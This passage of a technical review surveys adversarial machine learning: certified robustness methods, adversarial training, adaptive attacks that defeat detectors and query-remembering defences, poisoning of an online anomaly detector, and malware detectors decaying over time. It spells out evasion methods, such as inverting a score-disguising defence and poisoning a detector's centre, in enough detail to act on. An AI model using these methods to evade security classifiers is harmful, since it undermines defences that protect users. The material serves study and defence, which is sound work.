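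The short lengthscale preserved the original class more often overall, especially against one-step attacks that shifted each feature by more than 0.01, but the long one did better against optimised attacks, such as those that minimise the L2 distance. In the long version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues illustrate the reason with two interlocking half-moons of data. With a long lengthscale, the process makes confident predictions even far from its training data, so an input moved in one big step past the other class's examples can still get their label. A short lengthscale makes the boundary so uneven that a small, well-aimed change can cross it. They conclude that altering the curvature "merely changes which attacks" succeed.

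The processes could also abstain when their output was zero, which happens far from all training data. This option made no difference to the attacks at long lengthscales. At short lengthscales it helped or had no effect, except in two cases on Hidost, where it made things worse because the forced answer had happened to favour the larger class.

On Drebin, abstention cut accuracy on ordinary apps from 94 per cent to 54.4 per cent at the short lengthscale of 0.5, but at the long lengthscale of 1.9 accuracy was 94.8 per cent with or without it. The RBF formula may explain the difference. Two apps that differ in 50 yes-or-no features have a similarity of about 0.001 at the long lengthscale and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, effectively zero, at the short one. Without abstention, the process gives such an app a default class, and on Drebin the default was evidently often right. The accuracy figures are not entirely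 consistent, however. On spam, abstention appears to raise accuracy from 91.7 to 92.6 per cent at the short lengthscale, which is impossible if each abstention counts as an error.

The Drebin result shows what a classifier can lose by coming close to the secure classifier, which answers only near its training examples. The experiments otherwise have little bearing on the theorem, which is about whether a process classifies anything outside the training balls. They measured how often the processes misclassified a particular collection of altered inputs. All the processes tested had learned, so they could not be compared with one that had not. Testing two lengthscales per task also can't rule out a third that resists both kinds of attack. A process that withstands attacks borrowed from other models may still fail against an attack designed for it, so tests like these can't establish a guarantee,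 although a single counterexample can refute one.

### Computing a certificate

To establish a guarantee, the designer has to cover every change within the budget. For ReLU networks, a common type, deciding exactly whether any such change alters the output is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Practical methods therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary.

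Bound propagation calculates this range layer by layer. Suppose an input value of 5 may change by up to 2, and a network makes two copies of it, *a* and *b*, and labels the input spam if 2*a* − *b* is positive. Since *a* and *b* are always equal, the result lies between 3 and 7. The simplest form of bound propagation treats *a* and *b* as independent, so it puts 2*a* − *b* between −1 and 11. It cannot exclude a negative result and issues no certificate, although the label never changes. More elaborate versions track such relations, which takes more computation.

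A second approach limits how fast the scores can change. A network usually gives each class a score and picks the highest. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, an L2 change of length *r* moves the list of scores by at most *Lr*, and the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 *Lr*. The class therefore cannot change within a distance of

gap/(√2 *L*).

With *L* = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the two highest scores, the radius is 0.35. Computing it takes only an ordinary run of the network.

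*L* is hard to determine. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore restrict every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, which keeps the product at 1. They also have to train the network to produce large gaps. In an unrestricted network, a large gap gives little protection. In an example from Brau and colleagues, such a network had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a change of length 0.07 closed it. A restricted network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

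### Randomised smoothing

The third method works without access to the network's interior. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived its standard formula in 2019. The designer takes any classifier as a base and makes noisy copies of the input by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier assigns most often to these copies.

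Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier assigns a share *p* of the noisy copies to the more common one. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every L2 change shorter than

σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the largest share and Φ⁻¹ of the second largest. With two classes, this equals σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

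The proof considers the worst base classifier that would still produce the observed share. This classifier assigns the other class to the noisy copies that lie farthest in the direction the attacker moves the input, so that class fills a half-space. After a move of length *r*, the share of the original class has fallen to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), and no other such classifier would lower it further. In the example, the share is still at least 91 per cent after a move of 0.5 and 63 per cent after a move of 1. It cannot fall to one half, where the vote may change, until the move reaches 1.16.

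Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same class, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times the computation lengthens it by about half. The certificate still has a small chance of being false.

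More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, which is 24 times the radius of 1.16. The base classifier therefore has to be accurate on very noisy images to protect the clean image against a much smaller change.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but provides no certificate. At each step, the algorithm attacks the current training images, then adjusts the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used attacks of ten small moves in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Each move shifted every pixel value by up to 2/255 in the direction that raised the network's error, and kept the total change to any value within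 8/255. Such a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Researchers can only test the result with attacks, usually AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. A network's accuracy in this test is an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack, since a better attack might succeed where these four fail. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of the required radius, is a lower limit. The two limits can be several points apart. One restricted network has a certified accuracy of 64.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of 36/255, and *LipShiFT* (2025) reports 70.3 per cent for it under AutoAttack. If both figures come from the same trained network, its accuracy under the best possible attack lies between them.

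### Accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons of restricted networks. Its networks have up to two billion parameters, far more than most earlier networks of this type. For L∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, Bartoldson and colleagues still have the best attack-tested result, which Brau and colleagues describe as the state of the art in October 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares many robust networks under AutoAttack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All of these tests use pixel values from 0 to 1.

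| Data and classifier | Evidence | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | proof | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | proof | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | attacks | L∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | proof | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for larger changes | proof | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
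| ImageNet, networks in *VanillaBench* | attacks | L∞, 4/255 | 50–84% | 26–64% |

The rows with different distances are not comparable, because the proofs cover much smaller changes than the attack tests do. An L2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 14 per cent of its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than one of the 255 brightness steps each. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by eight steps at once, which is an L2 change of 1.74, 12 times as large.

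Certified accuracy has risen steadily. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 36/255, a restricted network from 2021 reached 61.4 per cent. A LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters reaches 73.2 per cent without extra training images and 79.2 per cent with added images from a generative model. Doubling the network's size as well raises this to 81.7 per cent. On ImageNet at an L2 budget of 1, certified accuracy rose from 14.2 per cent for an earlier network with 51 million parameters to 22.4 per cent for LipNeXt. Attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.7 per cent in 2023 to 73.7 per cent in 2024 and has not changed since.

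Robustness can still lower accuracy on unaltered images, and how much depends on the guarantee. In *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ test were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. With an L2 perturbation budget of 0.5, some robust networks matched or beat the ordinary reference. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network trained for a budget of 1 was 16 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained for 36/255.

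### Where robust accuracy levels off

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the error under attack with a formula of the form

*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but *E* remains. They also let *B* and *E* depend on how closely the generated images resembled real ones. Even for an unlimited supply of perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90 per cent.

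Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024. Training their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The formula helped predict good training settings, and one network trained with its help beat the previous record holder with less than a third as many parameters. But the prediction of a plateau extrapolates the fit to about a billion times more computation than any of their training runs used.

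They then tested three members of the research team on the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified. On average, the three gave 64 per cent of these images their original label. If people labelled all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted plateau. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which got 44 per cent of the misclassified images right.

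Some of the images no longer showed the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 as invalid because at most one of the four labellers had chosen the original label, and none had chosen it confidently. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people chose the same label as the network instead of the original. An ideal judge might well say that such an image shows a different animal, in which case the network is right and the attack has failed. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.5 per cent.

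That correction may be too generous to the network. The attack programs did not have to keep the object recognisable. If that had been required, they might have found a different change to the same photograph that fooled the network but not a person. The comparison with people is also rough, because only three took part, all from the team, and the attacks were aimed at the network rather than at them. Still, the study makes it likely that part of the remaining error comes from the budget, which is large enough to change some true labels. Most of the gap remains unexplained, since people still recognised most of the images that fooled the network.

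More recent results on certified networks suggest that a shortage of data also matters. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding images, clean accuracy rose from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3. A still larger network trained with generated images improved on both figures. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so 20 more points would take 16 times as many images. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, widening LipNeXt from 64 million to about a billion parameters raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

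### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong, as it was for the toy spam filter at (4, 9). Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, which testers can identify because they know the labels of the test images. After deployment, the user sees only the predicted class and the radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the input's true label, and that no existing method comes close to doing it. A certificate also doesn't stop an attacker who has found a misclassified input from sending it again.

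A large radius also doesn't mean that an input resembles the training data. In a linear classifier such as the toy filter, the radius grows with distance from the boundary, so inputs very unlike the training data may get the largest radii. A spam message with four sales phrases and 50 work words would be certified as legitimate out to a distance of 23. A designer who wants to exclude such inputs needs a separate rule for when the classifier should abstain.

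Changes that the chosen distance measures poorly can also get past a certificate. Moving an object one pixel to the left may leave it looking the same but alter thousands of pixel values, producing a large L2 change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L∞ robustness were also tested under other distances, the tests exposed failures that testing with one distance had missed. For text, researchers have begun to certify against a number of edits, which would suit a spam filter better than L2. But the attention layers in most modern language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no model of that type with certified radii comparable to those of image networks.

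The program that issues the certificates can have errors. The proofs hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Some programs also estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops at 0.8 when the true value is 1, every radius is 25 per cent too large. Researchers who checked one published certifier found such flaws and that an attacker could exploit them. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.4 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could change the network's output within that distance.

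### Certificates beside the impossibility proofs

Certificates are consistent with the proofs that errors lie close to most inputs, and smoothing relies on the same half-space calculation. Suppose a base classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph at σ = 0.5. The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies lie within 1.16 of an error. The smoothing formula for two classes implies that no change shorter than 1.16 to the clean photograph can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The vote is stable even though the base classifier is fragile around at least half of the copies, because errors remain a minority of the noisy copies after any change that short.

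The smoothed classifier makes mistakes too, so the concentration theorems also apply to it, but only at distances much larger than those current certificates cover. Fawzi and colleagues measured the theorem's limit for CIFAR-10 as 10 per cent of an average image's length. A uniformly mid-grey image has a length of 28, and 10 per cent of that is 20 times the L2 budget of 36/255. The theorems therefore allow certificates on most photographs at that budget, and LipNeXt provides them.

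The Gaussian process theorem is about a stricter promise, since its secure classifier must not answer outside the training balls. LipNeXt answers everywhere, but its designers can still promise before deployment that whenever the program correctly computes a radius, no L2 change smaller than that radius will alter the answer. The network learned its fixed rule from examples, so learning does not exclude this static guarantee.

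These test results don't guarantee that the next input will get a useful certified radius. If future photographs come from the same distribution as the 10,000 test images, about 82 per cent will get the right class and a radius of at least 36/255, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But an attacker who can choose any starting image can pick one next to a class boundary, where the radius is practically zero.

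## Attack tests of classifiers that detect, randomise or change

Most classifiers that detect hostile inputs, answer partly at random or change after deployment have no security proof, so their designers rely on attack tests. Many of these defences did well against existing attacks but failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose the toy filter's engineers notice that spammers are adding work words to move messages from (6, 2) to (6, 6). They add a detector that flags every message with more than five work words. It catches every message in a test with the old attack. But a spammer who knows about the detector can cut one sales phrase and add three work words, which gives (5, 5). This message is still spam, but the detector doesn't flag it and the filter lets it in. The detection rate for this new attack is zero, though the spammer's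 effort rises from 4 to 6 with the weights used earlier.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get past all of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of altered images against attackers who ranged from unaware of the detector to fully informed about it. One detector, from an earlier paper by Grosse and coauthors, was a neural network with an extra class for attacked images. On MNIST digits, it caught 98.5 per cent of the unaware attacker's images, but the informed attacker got past it every time with changes only 10 per cent larger on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which its designers had made no claims about, it caught 70 per cent of the unaware attacker's images but also flagged 40 per cent of ordinary ones.

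Such a detector learns what the output of particular attacks looks like. The informed attacker's program searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, so it avoids the signs the detector has learned. Against informed attackers, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

An adaptive test can also miss a weakness. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of combining the attack's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Tramèr later proved that a good detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which is another reason to doubt strong claims about detection.

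### What an attacker learns by probing

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who has no training data and can only submit inputs and see whether the classifier accepts them. They argue that three popular designs treat security as a static task and give this attacker too much information.

One design accepts only inputs close to the legitimate training examples, much as the secure classifier of Grosse, Smith and Backes answers only near its training points. On artificial data with ten features, it accepted 4 per cent of the attacker's inputs, while an ordinary two-class classifier accepted 99 per cent. On recordings of mouse movements, used to tell people from bots, the figures were 88 and 99 per cent. But successful attacks on the first design looked more like legitimate data. Sethi and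 colleagues consider this worse in the long run, because the defender can't retrain the classifier to reject those inputs without also rejecting honest users.

Whether this is a failure depends on the true labels. Sethi and colleagues count every input from the attacker as malicious. If the true label depends only on the features, an input surrounded by legitimate examples is probably legitimate, and the classifier is right to accept it. Their objection is stronger when the label depends on who sent the input, as with a bot that has learned to move a mouse like a person. No classifier that sees only the movements can tell such a bot from a person.

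Another design combines 50 simple classifiers, each trained on half of the features. In tests on five data sets, it was no harder to evade than a single simple classifier. A randomised version, which accepts an input with a probability equal to the share of the 50 that vote to accept it, reduced the attacker's success rate by 22.9 per cent on average. The attacker then sent each probe five times and kept only those that the classifier accepted every time, which raised the success rate again by 16.7 per cent. An input with a 0.99 chance of acceptance passes this check 95 per cent of the time, while one with a 0.5 chance passes only 3 per cent.

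Sethi and colleagues propose leaving half of the features out of the deployed classifier and using them only to notice attacks. About 99 per cent of attack inputs still evaded the classifier. But on phishing-website data, the share of successful attacks on which models trained on different features disagreed rose from 19 to 56 per cent, which would make them easier to notice. Accuracy on that data fell from 93.1 to 89.4 per cent. The attacker in this test learned only from probes, and one who also had genuine web pages could copy the hidden features from them.

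### Secret labels and disguised scores

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to give the defender a secret that works like a cryptographic key. Their program trains *M* networks, each to tell apart two groups of classes from its own random split. Every class has its own pattern of *M* group memberships. The program assigns an input to the class whose pattern best matches the networks' outputs, and abstains if more than a share *r* of the outputs differ from that pattern.

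An attacker who knows the training data but not the splits has to change many answers at once. About half of the splits separate the original class from any particular wrong one, and on those the altered input has to change the network's answer. If it fails to do so with probability δ, the answers disagree with the wrong class's pattern at a rate of at least δ/2 on average. The chance that the program accepts the input as that wrong class is therefore at most

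exp(−2*M*(δ/2 − *r*)²)

when *r* is below δ/2. With 200 networks, δ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, this is about 1 in 8,000.

The proof covers an attacker who chooses all his queries before seeing any answers. It also assumes, without proof, that δ is large enough for every allowed change. In tests on CIFAR-10 with two standard attacks transferred from another model, the assumption held for most pairs of classes, but attackers could make most of the networks classify many images as frogs. Shi and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to recognise frogs whichever group they are in. The full program did well against an attacker who trained his own model over ten rounds of queries. That attacker used earlier answers to choose later queries, but his final attack took only one step. Neither the proof nor the test covers attackers who make tens of thousands of queries, each based on the last answer.

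If the assumption holds, this is a static guarantee for a learned, fixed classifier against a narrowly limited attacker. The guarantee covers only changes to inputs that the classifier classifies correctly.

Other designers try to mislead attackers who can see a classifier's scores. Such an attacker tries many small changes to an image and keeps those that shrink the gap between the right class's score and the next highest. A defence called AAA reports false scores that leave the predicted class unchanged but often make the gap appear to grow when it has shrunk. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, adapted the attack to reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress. On ImageNet, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent.

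Fu and colleagues then designed a replacement that makes the reported gap jump up and down, and they say it withstood their own adaptive attacks. A harder test would be an attack that reverses the defence's formula. The defence divides the possible gaps into intervals of length τ. In each interval, it reports either a value above a fraction *h* of the way along, which rises with the true gap, or one below that fraction, which falls as the true gap rises. An attacker who knows τ and *h* can tell which case applies and calculate the true gap. For example, if τ = 8 and *h* = 0.3, the dividing value in the lowest interval is 2.4. A reported gap of 1.8 is below it, so the true gap is (2.4 − 1.8)/0.3 = 2. The defence can therefore mislead only attackers who don't know τ and *h*. It also has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted class, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

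### Remembering earlier queries

An attacker who improves an image step by step sends many similar queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking for these in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their defence stores each account's queries, compares every new query with the 50 most similar ones, and bans the account if the queries are too close on average. It is related to Goodfellow's memorisation defence, but also looks for near matches. They intended it to work alongside a defence against attacks prepared on another model, because such attacks need few queries or none.

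Attackers can avoid a ban by opening more accounts. A later defence, Blacklight, therefore keeps all users' queries in one store and refuses similar queries instead of banning anyone. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint so that it can search a large store quickly, and it empties the store about once a day. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. In their tests, no attack succeeded, even when attackers rotated or shifted their queries or added noise to make them look different.

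Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, defeated Blacklight and three similar defences. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is running, or whether there is one. He uses refusals to learn how similar two queries can be before they are refused, then makes his later queries just different enough to avoid refusal. Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and left the defences on throughout. The best of the resulting attacks raised the success rate against each defence from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Several modified versions of the defences did little better.

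If the defender refuses a wider range of similar queries, it also refuses more honest users, because they send similar inputs too. Suppose the chance that two unrelated honest queries count as too similar is one in 100 million. A defence that stores a million queries then refuses about 1 per cent of honest queries. If the defender widens the limit so that the chance is one in 10 million, it refuses 9.5 per cent. Storing ten times as many queries at the original limit has the same effect. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a general class of these defences can detect, given how often they refuse honest users.

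Tests in 2026 have not settled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that adds randomness to its queries so that their fingerprints differ. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected none of these attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a new detector that the attack by Feng and colleagues can get past only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar noise, but this is a prediction, and the attack it reports on was designed before the detector existed. The need for heavy noise stops only attackers who need an inconspicuous image. Someone trying to get banned pictures past an automatic filter may accept grainy ones, as long as people can recognise them.

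### Defences that adapt or retrain

Some defences run an extra optimisation for each input before answering. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a representative range of them on images. None was significantly more robust than a static defence, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect while using more computation. A defence that starts afresh for every input is still a fixed classifier, because the optimisation is part of its rule for classifying inputs.

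Retraining on observed attacks does change the classifier's rule. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *NetGuise* on classifiers that censors could use to recognise encrypted traffic from the first 30 packets of a connection. The attacker, who is trying to get round censorship, can pad or delay packets but can't shorten them or send them early. He succeeds if the classifier mistakes his traffic for that of one particular permitted application.

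In a four-round test, the attacker and the censor both retrained after each round. At the end, the attacker still succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for the best earlier method. Retraining probably helped the censor, because the attacker's average success rate in the same setting without retraining was about 82 per cent on each of two data sets. But this setting lets the attacker see all the early packets before altering any, which is impossible on a live connection. When the attacker had to alter each packet before seeing the next, the success rate without retraining was 33.2 per cent on one data set and 5.6 per cent on the other, so 43.5 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Wu and colleagues also found that the censor could reduce evasion substantially by observing more packets or relying less on features that the attacker can change directly.

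### What an update can undo

An evaluation made before deployment may not hold after the classifier changes. Suppose the toy filter has a certificate at (6, 2) for changes of up to 1 to each count. Users then complain that it blocks genuine offers, and the engineers relax the rule from *s* > *g* to *s* > *g* + 2. The filter still blocks the message at (6, 2), so an ordinary test on that message still passes. But a spammer can now cut one sales phrase and add one work word to reach (5, 3), which the old filter would have blocked and the new one lets through, so the certificate is no longer valid.

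Engineers can repeat the evaluation after every update, but this may be impractical if the classifier learns from each input. They can also try to prove a security guarantee about the updating procedure. The proof would have to account for poisoning, in which an attacker sends inputs that the classifier will learn from so that a later attack succeeds.

### An anomaly detector that learns from its traffic

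*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved limits on poisoning for a simple detector of unusual web requests. The detector represents *n* legitimate requests as points, takes their average as a centre, and accepts any new request within a radius of that centre. Because normal traffic changes, it keeps updating the centre with the requests it accepts.

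The attacker wants the classifier to accept a malicious request that is currently outside the radius. He sends harmless requests just inside the edge, in the direction of the malicious one, and each moves the centre a little closer to it. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm and its current state, so their analysis covers an adaptive attacker from the start. They prove that this strategy is his best against the versions below.

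If the detector keeps every request, each new one has less weight than the last. After *i* attack requests, the centre has moved by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of *n* requests, so that it can follow changes in normal traffic, the centre moves by *i*/*n* radii. For *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly the following numbers of requests.

| Distance of the malicious request beyond the edge | Full memory | Fixed window |
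|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Full memory protects strongly only against distant attacks. Kloft and Laskov collected real web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit, and the exploits typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge. At those distances, the two versions are almost equally easy to poison. In a test with 250 training requests, an attacker who controlled all new traffic needed at most about 88 poisoned requests for any of the exploits. His progress was linear even though the detector replaced the stored request most similar to each new one.

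The attacker does much worse if honest users send most of the traffic. Suppose he sends a share *v* of the requests and the centre has moved by *D* radii. Each of his requests moves it forward by 1/*n* radii, and each honest request pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, so the centre's expected displacement never exceeds

*v*/(1 − *v*)

radii, however long he continues. With 5 per cent of the traffic, he can move it by 0.053 radii on average, which is not enough for any of the 20 exploits. With 10 per cent he can reach five of them, and with 16 per cent all 20. For one exploit, the formula gives a critical share of 15.2 per cent. In a simulation, poisoning for that exploit failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

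The derivation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest requests. In practice, moving the centre leaves some of them outside the radius, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than, say, 0.5 per cent of honest requests, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating for a while. With this limit, the bound at a 14 per cent share rises only from 0.163 to 0.169 radii.

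The designer can state this guarantee before deployment, but it limits only the expected position of the centre, although in large windows the actual position is rarely far from the expected one. The guarantee also assumes that the average of honest traffic stays the same, yet the detector is updated because honest traffic changes. If that average drifts by 0.1 radii towards the malicious request, the attacker has to supply only the rest of the displacement, and his critical share for the exploit above falls from 15.2 to 7.3 per cent.

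A detector that never updated would be immune to this poisoning and would reject all of these exploits as long as they stayed outside its radius. It would also reject more and more legitimate requests as normal traffic changed. Neither version stops a malicious request that already lies inside the radius, because the proof limits only what an attacker gains by poisoning and doesn't cover imitation of normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov leave out attackers who send junk to cause false alarms, but an attacker who could trigger the limit on false alarms at will could keep the detector from learning at all.

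## Records from malware detectors, spam filters and AI safety filters in use

Malicious Android apps also change while a detector is in use, and many published tests did not show how much this matters. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps dated from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. Drebin checks which of many features an app has, and MaMaDroid looks at which of an app's functions call which others.

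Researchers usually test a malware detector by mixing apps of all dates, training it on a random nine-tenths of them and testing it on the rest. The detector can therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs. A random training set contains members of nearly every family, whereas a detector in use encounters families that did not exist when it was trained.

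When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the malware detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In an average month, Drebin caught 48 per cent of the malware, and 75 per cent of its alarms were correct.

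Part of the loss depends on how readily the detector flags apps as malicious. Raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10 to 25 per cent cut the number of malicious apps it missed over the two years from 3,851 to 2,815, but raised the number of false alarms from 965 to 2,156.

### What updates recover

Pendlebury and colleagues then compared several ways to slow the decline. In some, people label the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence each month, and engineers retrain it with those labels. In another, the detector leaves low-confidence apps unclassified for people to inspect.

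| Maintenance over two years | Apps for people to check | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Abstain on doubtful apps | 10,283 (Drebin), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label 1% of apps and retrain | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label 10% and retrain | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label 25% and retrain | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label all and retrain | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

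Labelling one app in a hundred recovered about as much of Drebin's lost performance as abstaining did, with a fourteenth of the human work. Abstention made MaMaDroid slightly worse, perhaps because its confidence scores were high for much of the malware it missed. Labelling more than a quarter of the apps gained almost nothing. Even with every app labelled, neither detector returned to its score in the shuffled test, because each month brings apps unlike any before. The study's extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also concludes that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

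The row for 1 per cent is probably closest to what a company can manage. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to the Google Play store each day and that an average company can review 80 a day by hand. Labels also arrive late. According to *CITADEL* (2025), antivirus vendors may take weeks to agree about a new variant. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained each month with labels that had had at least a year to settle, so their scores after retraining are somewhat optimistic. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for changes in the data without using labels, so that engineers know when to retrain.

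Recent tests still show steep declines in accuracy. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector called CL-Malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, was 92.5 per cent accurate on apps from 2017 and 61.5 per cent accurate on those from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.4 per cent for the same detector on apps from 2021, so these figures depend a good deal on the setup. Both papers use CL-Malware as a baseline for their own methods, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of it. *McNdroid* (2026), which covers 12 years of apps, also found that long-term changes in malware weaken detection and cause problems for methods meant to adapt to them.

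The new methods in *Moirae* and *MARD* use AI agents to analyse what an app does, and their accuracy stayed around 90 per cent on apps from 2021. This is promising, but the agents' underlying models may have been trained on text written after 2021, including descriptions of the test malware, which would break the rule that training data must be older than test data. The agents in *Moirae* also missed nearly a quarter of the malware from 2021, because some apps do nothing malicious until particular conditions arise.

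### Ordinary change and deliberate evasion

These declines have at least two causes. *DRMD* explains that developers of harmless apps keep adding features, while malware writers imitate harmless apps to avoid detection. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks as "worst-case concept drift", where concept drift means any change in the data over time. A falling F1 score doesn't distinguish between these causes. An app that Drebin missed in 2016 may belong to a new family, use new Android functions or be disguised, and someone would have to examine it to find out.

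Cavallaro (2023), in *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, argues that attackers respond to a new detector immediately, and that their response shifts the data. That is plausible for products that protect millions of phones. But Pendlebury and colleagues, including Cavallaro, ran their detectors on stored apps in a laboratory. Most malware writers in 2015 had no reason to try to evade Drebin. Much of its decline may therefore be ordinary change, or a side effect of disguises meant for other detectors.

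The records also leave out the most successful evasions. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled apps using a service that runs many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded the rest, about 13 per cent of the full collection. Malware that no program flagged was therefore counted as harmless, and if Drebin had caught it, the test would have recorded a false alarm.

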